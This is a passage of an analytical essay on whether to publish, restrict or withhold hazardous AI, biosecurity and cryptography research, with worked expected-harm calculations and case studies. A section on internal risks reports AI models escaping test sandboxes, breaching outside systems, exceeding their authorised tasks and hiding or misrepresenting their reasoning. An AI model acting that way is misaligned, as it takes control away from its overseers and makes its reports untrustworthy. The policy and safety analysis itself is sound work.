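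The protection is weaker against someone with the skill to modify the model. Biosecurity researchers have since reported that further training can restore some of the missing ability. The developers can't prevent or even detect such changes, because anyone can download the weights. Better scores on a computer test show that the exclusion isn't permanent, but they don't mean that someone could create a working virus.

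Suppose the vaccine laboratory could leave out some data and keep 80% of the model's benefit but only 10% of its added harm. Publishing the reduced model would save 40 lives, and would add 200 expected deaths if the model is hazardous. Publishing would therefore be better than withholding if the probability of a hazard is below 20%. If skilled users could restore enough of the missing ability to bring the added harm back up to 50%, the expected deaths would rise to 1,000 and the threshold would fall to 4%. A team that releases weights should therefore estimate how much harm the model could do after a capable attacker has modified it.

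Virologists can fairly complain that the exclusion denied them a useful tool, and cautious critics have some grounds to say it offers false security. The alternatives also have drawbacks. Hosting the model instead of releasing its weights would have given the developers more control, but other laboratories could not have studied or adapted the weights. A separate version for vetted virologists could have recovered some of the lost benefit, though it would have needed strong security. Some scientists would also restrict access to the riskiest data, to make it harder for an attacker to replace what the developers had removed.

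### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't offer it to the public. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a general release would endanger systems before their owners could protect them. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to selected partners, including large technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software. Anthropic also published a detailed report on the model and said the model had found thousands of serious flaws.

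This hazard had no simple fix, because defenders have to find flaws in order to repair them. Training the model to refuse such work would have hindered defenders too, as similar refusals did at Hugging Face. The possible harms included attacks on hospitals, banks and power grids, and it is hard to put a firm upper limit on the damage. But defenders can patch individual flaws, so a delay could do lasting good.

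Critics could accuse the developer of Mythos Preview of seeking publicity, as they had accused OpenAI over GPT-2, but the claims about Mythos Preview were easier to check. A software company can examine a reported flaw and see whether it is real, whereas GPT-2's effect on propaganda could only be forecast. Publishing the findings created an idea hazard by showing attackers and rival developers what was possible, but it also gave the owners of vulnerable systems a reason to fix them quickly.

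A more difficult objection is that restricting access to chosen partners concentrates power. Whittlestone and Ovadya want institutions that would stop laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral third party should decide who gets early access. This could also protect outside testers who might fear losing access if they reported something unflattering. Anthropic could reply that when a partner fixes a widely used program, everyone who installs the update benefits. That reply is weaker for small software projects without access and for hospitals that update their systems slowly.

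Adding partners spreads the benefit but makes a leak more likely, as Solaiman and colleagues noticed when they shared GPT-2. If each partner had an independent 1% chance of letting an unauthorised person use the model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten partners and about 39% with 50. A leak of the weights would be worse, because Anthropic couldn't recall the copies. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman.

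It is too early to say how much harm the restriction prevented. If the four-to-seven-month gap that Commey cites also applied to Mythos Preview, models with downloadable weights would match its cyber skills between August and November 2026. The value of the head start would depend on how many important systems the partners had protected by then.

### Risks that remain when a model stays internal

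The break-even formula gives withholding a value of zero, which assumes that a withheld model does no harm. That assumption is fair for an unpublished paper that is locked away, but much less safe for an AI model that can act on computers, because its developer usually keeps testing and using it.

According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. These incidents happened during testing and did not depend on either company releasing a model.

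In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it didn't stay within its authorised tasks reliably enough. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist with difficult tasks. The danger from GPT-2 came mainly from what users might do with it, so withholding it from them removed most of the danger. A model that exceeds its instructions can do so when the developer's own staff use it, as well as when customers do.

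Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. Many employees reportedly no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Mills's sources said that the models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. If so, developers can't rely on a model's stated reasoning to judge whether it is safe to use.

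The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. The article doesn't establish how common these views are or how often the models misbehave. But Anthropic's reply supports the article's central point. A spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* (2026) also reports researchers' warnings that internal testing and use carry risks.

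To include these risks, let K be the expected harm from internal use that happens only if the developer withholds the model. The break-even probability becomes

p = (B + K) / H

Suppose the vaccine laboratory keeps using its model internally, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people, or 10 expected deaths. If the risk is the same whether or not the laboratory publishes, K is zero and the threshold stays at 2.5%. If publication would remove the risk, perhaps because outside researchers would find the fault in time, K is 10 and the threshold rises to 3%.

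But the laboratory could also avoid those 10 deaths by shutting the model down, without exposing anyone to the risks of publication. Internal danger is therefore a reason to secure the model better, restrict what staff can do with it, or stop running it, but seldom a good reason to release it. Continued internal use is worthwhile only if it saves more than 10 lives in expectation.

Internal use can bring benefits. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem. Companies can publish such results, or sell narrower products, while withholding the underlying model. This preserves some of the benefit, but it gives outsiders less opportunity to find faults and gives the company a commercial reason to keep the model running. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives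 would put profit before safety.

The decision about access may therefore come too late. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic says it delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to allow more time for security. A delay at that stage also reduces the risks of internal use, because there is not yet a model to misuse, steal or lose control of.

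## Security flaws disclosed in stages

Delaying publication usually reduces the benefit of research and only postpones the harm. But if the research finds a security flaw that someone can fix, a delay can permanently prevent most of the harm. Software researchers have relied on delayed disclosure for years, and AI researchers have recently used it in biology and cryptography.

Suppose a team finds a flaw with the same benefit and added harm as the vaccine model, so that publishing it would save 50 lives and, if it is hazardous, add 2,000 expected deaths. Defenders need six months to repair it. Waiting for the repair loses a tenth of the benefit but removes nine-tenths of the added harm. If p is the probability that the flaw is hazardous, publishing now saves a net 50 − 2,000p lives, and publishing after the repair saves 45 − 200p. Publishing after the repair is better than publishing now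 if p is above 0.28%, and better than never publishing if p is below 22.5%. It is therefore the best of the three options even for a team that can't tell whether p is 1% or 20%. The calculation leaves out the chance that attackers find the flaw during the six months.

### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order could help someone produce a toxin or a dangerous virus. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist there, began testing whether AI could defeat these checks. With the biochemist David Baker, they used protein-design software to generate altered versions of the toxin ricin. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*, they sent the sequences to four DNA companies, and virtually all of the sequences passed the screening. Jake Beal, whose team makes one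 of the screening programs, ran 10,000 altered versions of a toxin through it, and it caught almost none.

After the software makers updated their programs, the programs caught almost all the potentially hazardous sequences. *The Paraphrase Project*, the researchers' own summary, reports only that detection greatly improved for the variants more likely to work like the original proteins.

Nobody made any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. If most wouldn't have worked, the flaw was less serious than the first results suggested. The researchers could have found out only by producing toxins, but they didn't need to know before acting, because the updates were worth having even if the hazard was fairly unlikely.

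The researchers wrote up their first results for a workshop in October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told them, "You probably don't want to distribute this." The researchers then worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to develop tests and updates. Horvitz explains in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that they postponed publication until the updates were widely in use. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

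The researchers spent some of that time deciding what to publish, and consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts for weeks. Opinions were divided between full transparency, which would let others reproduce the work and build on it, and restraint. *Science* rejected the first version because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study.

The solution was managed access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. The data and code are tiered by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted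 organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently.

The board that reviewed the bird flu papers in 2012 had wanted something like this, but officials couldn't set it up in time. Microsoft believes that *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard.

The need to restrict the material is less obvious once the updates were in place. Someone might still use it to look for sequences that the new software misses, or to target a company that hadn't updated. But a repair leaves less harm for managed access to prevent. In the numerical example, suppose managed access again keeps 70% of the benefit and 10% of the harm. It is then better than full publication when the hazard probability is above 0.83% without a repair, or above 7.5% after one. If managed access keeps 95% of the benefit,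 the threshold after a repair falls to 1.25%. The case for the IBBIS tiers therefore depends on how easily legitimate researchers can get what they need.

### Weaknesses in HAWK and AES

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found new attacks on two cryptographic designs. The software flaws the model had found earlier were mostly programmers' mistakes, which a patch can correct. A weakness in a design is harder to fix because every correct implementation has it, as *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) explains. The designers have to change the design or its settings, and then everyone who uses it has to switch.

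One of the designs was HAWK, a digital signature scheme, or method of proving who sent a message or issued a software update. Its designers intended it to resist quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find an attack that halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. The attack worked within a few hours on a deliberately weak version. For HAWK-512, a stronger version, it cut the estimated work from 2^150 basic operations to at most 2^108, which is still far too much for any computer.

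The other was AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Its standard 128-bit version scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers regularly attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. Mythos Preview made the best attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. But an attacker would still need to choose 2^105 messages and collect their encrypted forms, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. The blog Cryptography Engineering calls this a modest improvement and points out that nobody can run the attack to confirm the speedup.

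Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they helped verify it. Anthropic also consulted academics and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published both papers in full, with code demonstrating the HAWK attack, and announced the HAWK result on NIST's public mailing list.

Full publication was easy to justify even though the HAWK attack works. No product in use depends on HAWK, and the full version of AES is unaffected, so publication did almost no direct harm. It had a substantial benefit because NIST was still deciding whether to make HAWK a standard. If Anthropic had withheld the attack, the weakness might have ended up in real products, and disclosing it then would have been much more dangerous.

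The weeks between June and the announcement therefore did little to protect users, but gave people time to check the results. Two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. A false claim about HAWK could have wasted reviewers' time or ruined the chances of a sound design, much as the botulinum false alarm misled people about a toxin.

A much longer delay would probably have achieved nothing. An anonymous preprint dated 17 July described a weaker attack on HAWK by a different route, and its apparent author later credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with finding the attack.

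The announcement did carry an idea hazard. It showed that about $100,000 of computing can reveal a weakness that experts had missed, and it included some of the instructions the researchers had given the model. The main concern in *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* is obscure ciphers in industrial equipment and small devices, which few experts have examined. Owners often don't know which ciphers their equipment relies on, and some of it can't be updated. But a warning gives them a reason to find out, and the GPT-5.6 result suggests that attackers could have got the idea without Anthropic.

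Anthropic raises the harder question of what researchers should do if a model breaks a cipher that people already use. It says the answer will need input from academia, government and industry.

### Google's proof without disclosure

Google's quantum computing researchers had already faced a version of that question in March 2026, in work that wasn't about AI. Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the internet rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could do so in minutes. That was about a twentieth as many qubits as previously estimated. Nobody has yet built a machine nearly that large.

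The estimate depended on two new circuits, which are detailed sequences of operations for a quantum computer. The team had published such circuits before, but co-author Craig Gidney recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that this time some people questioned whether publishing was wise. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a powerful enough machine within years, but put the chance above 10%. If someone did, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their cryptography in time.

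Babbush and colleagues argued that a flaw that takes years to repair justifies a much longer embargo than the few months usual for software. But they also thought silence would be dangerous, because people who overestimate what an attack requires may put off preparing for it. In Babbush and Neven (2026), *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Google says it consulted the US government before publishing. It then released its estimate of what an attack requires but withheld the quantum circuits.

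As a result, outsiders couldn't check the claim in the usual way. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a subscriber to a cryptography mailing list asked for an independent review and admitted having doubts about attacks whose details are secret and which no existing computer can run.

#### How the proof works

Google's answer was a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, gives a simple example. A program adds two secret numbers and gets 5. The proof lets anyone confirm that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but doesn't reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

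In Google's case, the secret was a circuit. The program ran it on about 9,000 test inputs, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and the most resource-intensive operations. The program generated the inputs from the circuit itself, which made it very hard for Google to choose easy ones. Anyone could then confirm, without seeing the circuit, that Google had one of the stated size that passed the tests.

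The proof shows only that the circuit performs the attack's most computationally demanding step correctly on most inputs. The figure of 500,000 qubits also depends on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof can't confirm. Symbolic Software (2026) judged the approach reasonable in principle for "a disclosure problem that has no good precedent".

The proof is also only as reliable as the software behind it. About two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits used bugs in Google's program to forge a proof of a nonexistent circuit that seemed to outperform Google's and needed none of the most resource-intensive operations. Trail of Bits could find the bugs only because Google had published the program. Google fixed them, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs shift trust from scientific experts to programming languages, software and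 cryptographers rather than removing the need for it.

An AI developer could use the same technique to prove that a secret model had achieved a certain score on a test, if the model were small enough for the computation to be practical. But the proof couldn't show that the score measured anything dangerous. The technique works best for claims that a program can check completely, and few claims about misuse can be checked that way.

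#### How long the secret lasted

The secret lasted about two months, until a French researcher described similar circuits in full in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026). These circuits needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer of the resource-intensive operations. Gidney says Google's team hadn't expected the secret to last the year, because one of its own papers, published four months before the proof, had explained a key technique in a different context.

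Gidney now thinks researchers should "just publish openly". He argues that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, makes the solution easier to find because they know it exists, and lets criminals or spies know whom to pressure for it. The first effect is a version of the attention hazard and the second a version of the idea hazard. A zero-knowledge proof may make both worse by removing any doubt that the solution exists.

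In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson compares Google's decision with that of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium a chain reaction would need and kept the answer secret. Google, however, announced its conclusion publicly.

The embargo needed to last until people had replaced the vulnerable cryptography, and Google's own target for that is 2029. The secret lasted only two months, so withholding the circuits probably prevented very little harm. Suppose releasing only the estimate kept 90% of the benefit of full publication but also 95% of the harm, because others soon found similar circuits. It would then not be the best choice at any hazard probability. Google couldn't have known that the secret would last such a short time, but it could have given more weight to what it had already published.

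### What each team released

The three teams faced the same choice between publishing, managing access and withholding, but they had different prospects of a repair.

| Result | Prospect of a repair | What the team published | What it restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in DNA screening | Software updates, after ten months of work | The findings, after the updates were widely in use | Sensitive data and code, available through IBBIS |
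| Weakness in HAWK | The designers can change it before anyone uses it | The full attack, with code | Nothing |
| Faster attack on seven-round AES | None needed | The full attack | Nothing |
| Quantum attack on elliptic curves | Replacement of the cryptography, over several years | The cost of the attack, with a proof | The circuits |

Google could have given vetted cryptographers access to the circuits, so that they could check and improve them. But the circuits might then have leaked sooner, and most defenders needed only the estimate.

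### What restricted access costs

Restricted access makes results harder to reproduce. IBBIS lets approved scientists repeat the screening study, but their confidentiality agreements may limit what they can share. If one of them found a mistake, other researchers might have to accept the claim without checking it or apply for access themselves.

A zero-knowledge proof lets others check a claim without giving them anything to build on. That matters for defence as well as for science, because defenders need to know the fewest resources an attack could require. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents tried to improve the main step of the quantum attack. By 26 July, their best circuit scored more than 50% lower than Google's on a combined measure of qubits and resource-intensive operations. The comparison isn't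 exact because the contest used somewhat different rules. Still, defenders who relied on Google's figure in March may have overestimated the resources an attack would need. The improvement may also help a future attacker. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation is an author of both papers, so at least one person involved in withholding the circuits later helped to develop better ones in public.

Restricting access can also be unfair. An applicant to IBBIS has to give an affiliation, which is easy for a professor at a well-known university and harder for an independent researcher or someone at a small company abroad. Microsoft says the committee admits legitimate scientists doing relevant research, so access depends largely on how the committee interprets "legitimate". The committee could publish how many applications it rejects and why, and let applicants appeal.

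Advance warnings also favour some defenders over others. Anthropic and Google both informed the US government early, though neither describes giving other governments the same notice. This did little harm with HAWK, which nobody uses. But if a model broke a cipher used worldwide, a government with advance notice could protect its own systems, and its intelligence agencies could also read other countries' messages until everyone else found out.

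Gatekeepers can also fail. IBBIS's endowment and succession plan reduce the risk that the material will disappear, but they don't ensure that the committee will declassify it at the right time. People will blame the committee if it releases something harmful, but few will notice if withholding material prevents a useful study. A fixed date for reviewing each tier would help. Gidney's point about criminals and spies also applies, since it is now public knowledge which organisation holds the sensitive files.

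### When there is no repair to wait for

Some flaws can't be fully repaired. About 1.7 million bitcoins are held in an early type of address whose public keys are visible, and many of their owners have died or lost access. Upgrading Bitcoin would protect people who move their coins to new addresses, which these owners can't or won't do. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million dormant bitcoins may be vulnerable. Because some of these coins will never be moved, an embargo that lasted until every coin was safe would be permanent.

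Many other AI results, including voice cloning, have the same problem. Nobody can patch people's susceptibility to a persuasive argument, for example. If researchers discover how to remove the safeguards from a model with downloadable weights, the developer can improve the next model but can't repair the copies people already have. A team that withholds such a result "until there is a defence" may never be able to publish it, so the team should weigh the benefits and harms of withholding it permanently.

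The screening project shows that defenders can sometimes reduce a danger without changing the technology that creates it. Nobody could recall the protein-design software, which was open source. But a person who designs a protein on a computer usually has to order DNA to make it, and *The Paraphrase Project* calls this step a choke point. Better checks on DNA orders reduced the danger. Similarly, a bank can stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, even though it can't stop anyone from cloning the voice.

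A team without an obvious repair should therefore trace the steps between its result and the harm, and look for one that a few organisations control. For the vaccine laboratory, that step might be DNA synthesis, if an attacker would have to order the DNA. Before the laboratory published, the DNA companies would need to know what to look for in orders. The laboratory would also have to estimate how many attackers could make the DNA themselves or buy it from a company that doesn't check orders, because better screening would not stop them.

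## Controlled trials of whether AI help makes harmful tasks easier

A laboratory can run an *uplift trial* to find out how much its model would help an attacker. Researchers give volunteers a harmless version of a dangerous task and let a randomly chosen half use the model. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a large enough gap between their success rates is probably due to the model.

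The result mainly helps estimate the hazard probability (p), since a model that doesn't help people do the task is unlikely to give them a real ability to cause harm. It also helps estimate the added harm (H). If a model multiplies attackers' chance of success by k, and the number of attempts stays the same, the model accounts for 1 − 1/k of their successes, or half of them if k is 2. The vaccine laboratory assumed that publication accounts for 20% of the misuse, which corresponds to only a 25% increase in the chance of success, and an effect that small is hard to detect.

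### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a real laboratory, held in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Seventy-six of them could search the internet but not use AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

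The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

Nine completions are too few to support a firm conclusion. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI help cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

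Other measures mostly favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

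### Why models do better on written tests

Models look far more capable on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, consists of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading virologists averaged 22% on portions of the test and novices with AI help scored 28%. Recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which used several written tests, found that novices with AI help were about 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it.

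These scores can be right even if the models did little to help novices in the laboratory. Test questions are written by experts and describe the problem completely, so someone who knows no virology can paste one into a model and copy the answer. *LLM Novice Uplift* lists this as one of the ways participants used the models. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough for the model to help, and judge the reply. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War bioweapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

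The participants' behaviour fits this explanation. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and those who used the models more were no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

A high test score is therefore evidence that a model has useful knowledge, but much weaker evidence that a particular person could use that knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly describes the virology test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

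### Bad advice or unskilled hands

At first, lack of manual skill seemed to explain most of the failures at assembling DNA. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set, which they could do at a computer, and then put them together in the laboratory. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group requested the right pieces, but only 12 completed the task.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many people had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. In their last attempt, 27 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, a success rate of 41% instead of 21%.

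The people who planned correctly may also have been more skilled at hands-on work, so 41% probably overestimates how well the rest would have done with a correct plan. But the conversations show that the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

If bad advice caused much of the failure, the trial's result will become outdated sooner, because better models give better advice but can't do the manual work. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) also argues that manual skill is a weaker protection than people often claim. It estimates that a novice can learn basic techniques within weeks without supervision, whereas learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. The trial partly supports this argument, since more than half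 of the internet group learned to grow cells, many more than the researchers had expected. But hardly anyone completed all three core tasks, so most of those who learned this technique did not complete the whole process.

### What a null result does to the hazard probability

Suppose the vaccine laboratory runs an identical trial of its own model and gets the same counts. Before the trial, it thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is hazardous, meaning here that it doubles the odds of success, and a 90% chance that it has no effect. These figures are invented. (When success is this rare, doubling the odds nearly doubles the probability.)

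Given nine completions in total, the chance that exactly four are in the AI group is 25.1% if the model has no effect, and 10.5% if it doubles the odds. By Bayes' rule, the new hazard probability is

(10% × 10.5%) / (10% × 10.5% + 90% × 25.1%) = 4.4%

The result more than halves the laboratory's estimate, but it doesn't justify publication. If the model doubles attackers' success, publication accounts for half of the 1% chance of misuse instead of a fifth. H is then 5,000 expected deaths, and the break-even probability is 1%.

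The laboratory could also define a hazardous model as one with a smaller or larger effect. For each definition, the table starts from a 10% probability that the model is hazardous.

| Effect of a hazardous model on the odds of success | Chance of the trial's result if the model is hazardous | Hazard probability after the trial | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 21.2% | 8.6% | 2.5% |
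| 2 times | 10.5% | 4.4% | 1% |
| 3 times | 4.1% | 1.8% | 0.75% |

In every row, the laboratory should still withhold the model or restrict access to it. The trial provides the least evidence about the smallest effect, because a model that raises the odds by a quarter would produce this result almost as often as a model that gives no help. If a hazardous model doubles the odds, the trial would change the decision only for a laboratory that started with a hazard probability between 1% and about 2.4%.

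Three independent trials with the same counts would reduce the probability of a doubling from 10% to 0.8%, just below the threshold. If the worst outcome were 10 million deaths instead of one million, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the laboratory would need six such trials.

This calculation uses only the main measure, which slightly favoured the internet group. The pooled estimate is less reassuring. It implies a roughly 13% chance that AI help at least doubles success on a typical task, assuming its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves some caution, but it uses much more of the data.

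A larger trial would give a clearer answer. Hong and colleagues planned their trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Given the success rate they found in the internet group, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A 90% chance would require roughly 440 people in each group, by the standard formula. Researchers could also choose easier tasks or allow more time, so that more people finish.

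### Skilled users and newer models

A trial of novices can't rule out a hazard from people who already know some biology, because they need less help and are better at spotting bad advice. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, an early trial with GPT-4, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. Access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant.

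Later models seem to help experts more. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments with its Mythos and Opus models than with the internet alone. Every plan still contained an error that would have made it fail. But an expert might find and correct such an error in the laboratory, and a written test can't measure that.

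It is also hard to run trials fast enough to keep up with new models. In a piece published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's senior authors notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. He proposes running one about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests, which developers can use on each new model, are a good guide to what people can do.

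That schedule suits a model kept on the developer's own servers, because the developer can strengthen the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. The same post warns that it doesn't work for irreversible releases. A team that wants to publish a model's weights therefore needs trial evidence beforehand, and the evidence should cover that model or one at least as capable. The 2025 trial can't provide this for a model released in late 2026. Hindustan Times reported that the group expected to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026, so a team with a similar model could have reason to wait for it.

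### When the trial is itself a hazard

Even a large trial with the latest models wouldn't measure all of the danger, because researchers have to use harmless substitutes. Participants in the 2025 trial didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous process. An attacker would have to do all of this, so the trial may have made the work look easier than it is. But an attacker could also practise for longer than the trial's eight weeks, or spend months learning to use the models well.

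A more realistic test would involve making the components of a biological weapon to measure uplift, but that would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times. Similarly, when Microsoft's researchers tested DNA screening, they were told that making the proteins they had designed might be "interpreted as pursuing the development of bioweapons".

Publishing a trial can also create an information hazard. For example, a detailed account of where novices failed could show attackers which problems to solve first. Before Hong and colleagues published, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and approved publication. Two organisations that had funded the trial each had one representative on the board, so it wasn't fully independent.

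If researchers or their advisers are more willing to publish reassuring results than alarming ones, the public record will make models look safer than they are. Hong and colleagues reduced this problem by registering their trial before it began, so outsiders could have noticed if the results had never appeared. A team that relies on published trials should also look for registered trials that have finished but whose results have not been published.

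## Expert forecasts and risk estimates

An uplift trial can't measure how many people would try to start an epidemic, how often they would succeed in their own laboratories, or how many people would die. The vaccine laboratory needs those numbers to estimate the added harm (H), and must get them from records of past incidents or from experts' judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 specialists found problems with both sources. Incident records seldom show whether AI played a part, and experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to start from.

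### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of how language models might change the risk of an epidemic. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters chosen for their strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Both groups estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain capabilities.

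| Condition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards were closed weights, protection against *jailbreaks* (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and a legal duty on DNA companies to screen customers and orders. According to these medians, they would remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk, close to the vaccine example's assumption that managed access removes 90% of the added harm. No laboratory could achieve this reduction alone, because the screening duty requires a law.

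The experts' estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when they imagined a world in which AI had reached the capability by early 2026. Several companies would probably have such models in that world, so a laboratory that released one more would account for only part of the increase.

### How far to trust the forecasters

Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

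Experts were late to expect high test scores from AI, but they overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory trial described in the last section. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the trial's results were known. The median virologist expected 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks and the median forecaster with a strong record expected 16%, but only 5.2% did. A team that corrects for only one of these errors could end up with a worse estimate than if it had corrected for neither.

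The early success on the virology test also casts doubt on the 1.5% forecast. Once AI had met the condition, the experts' own answers implied a risk of about 1.5%. But Parry and colleagues began their survey after that, and their median forecast for a very similar event was still 0.3%, even though their slightly broader definition also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two groups may have held different views, or people may react more strongly to a capability when they imagine it than when it arrives.

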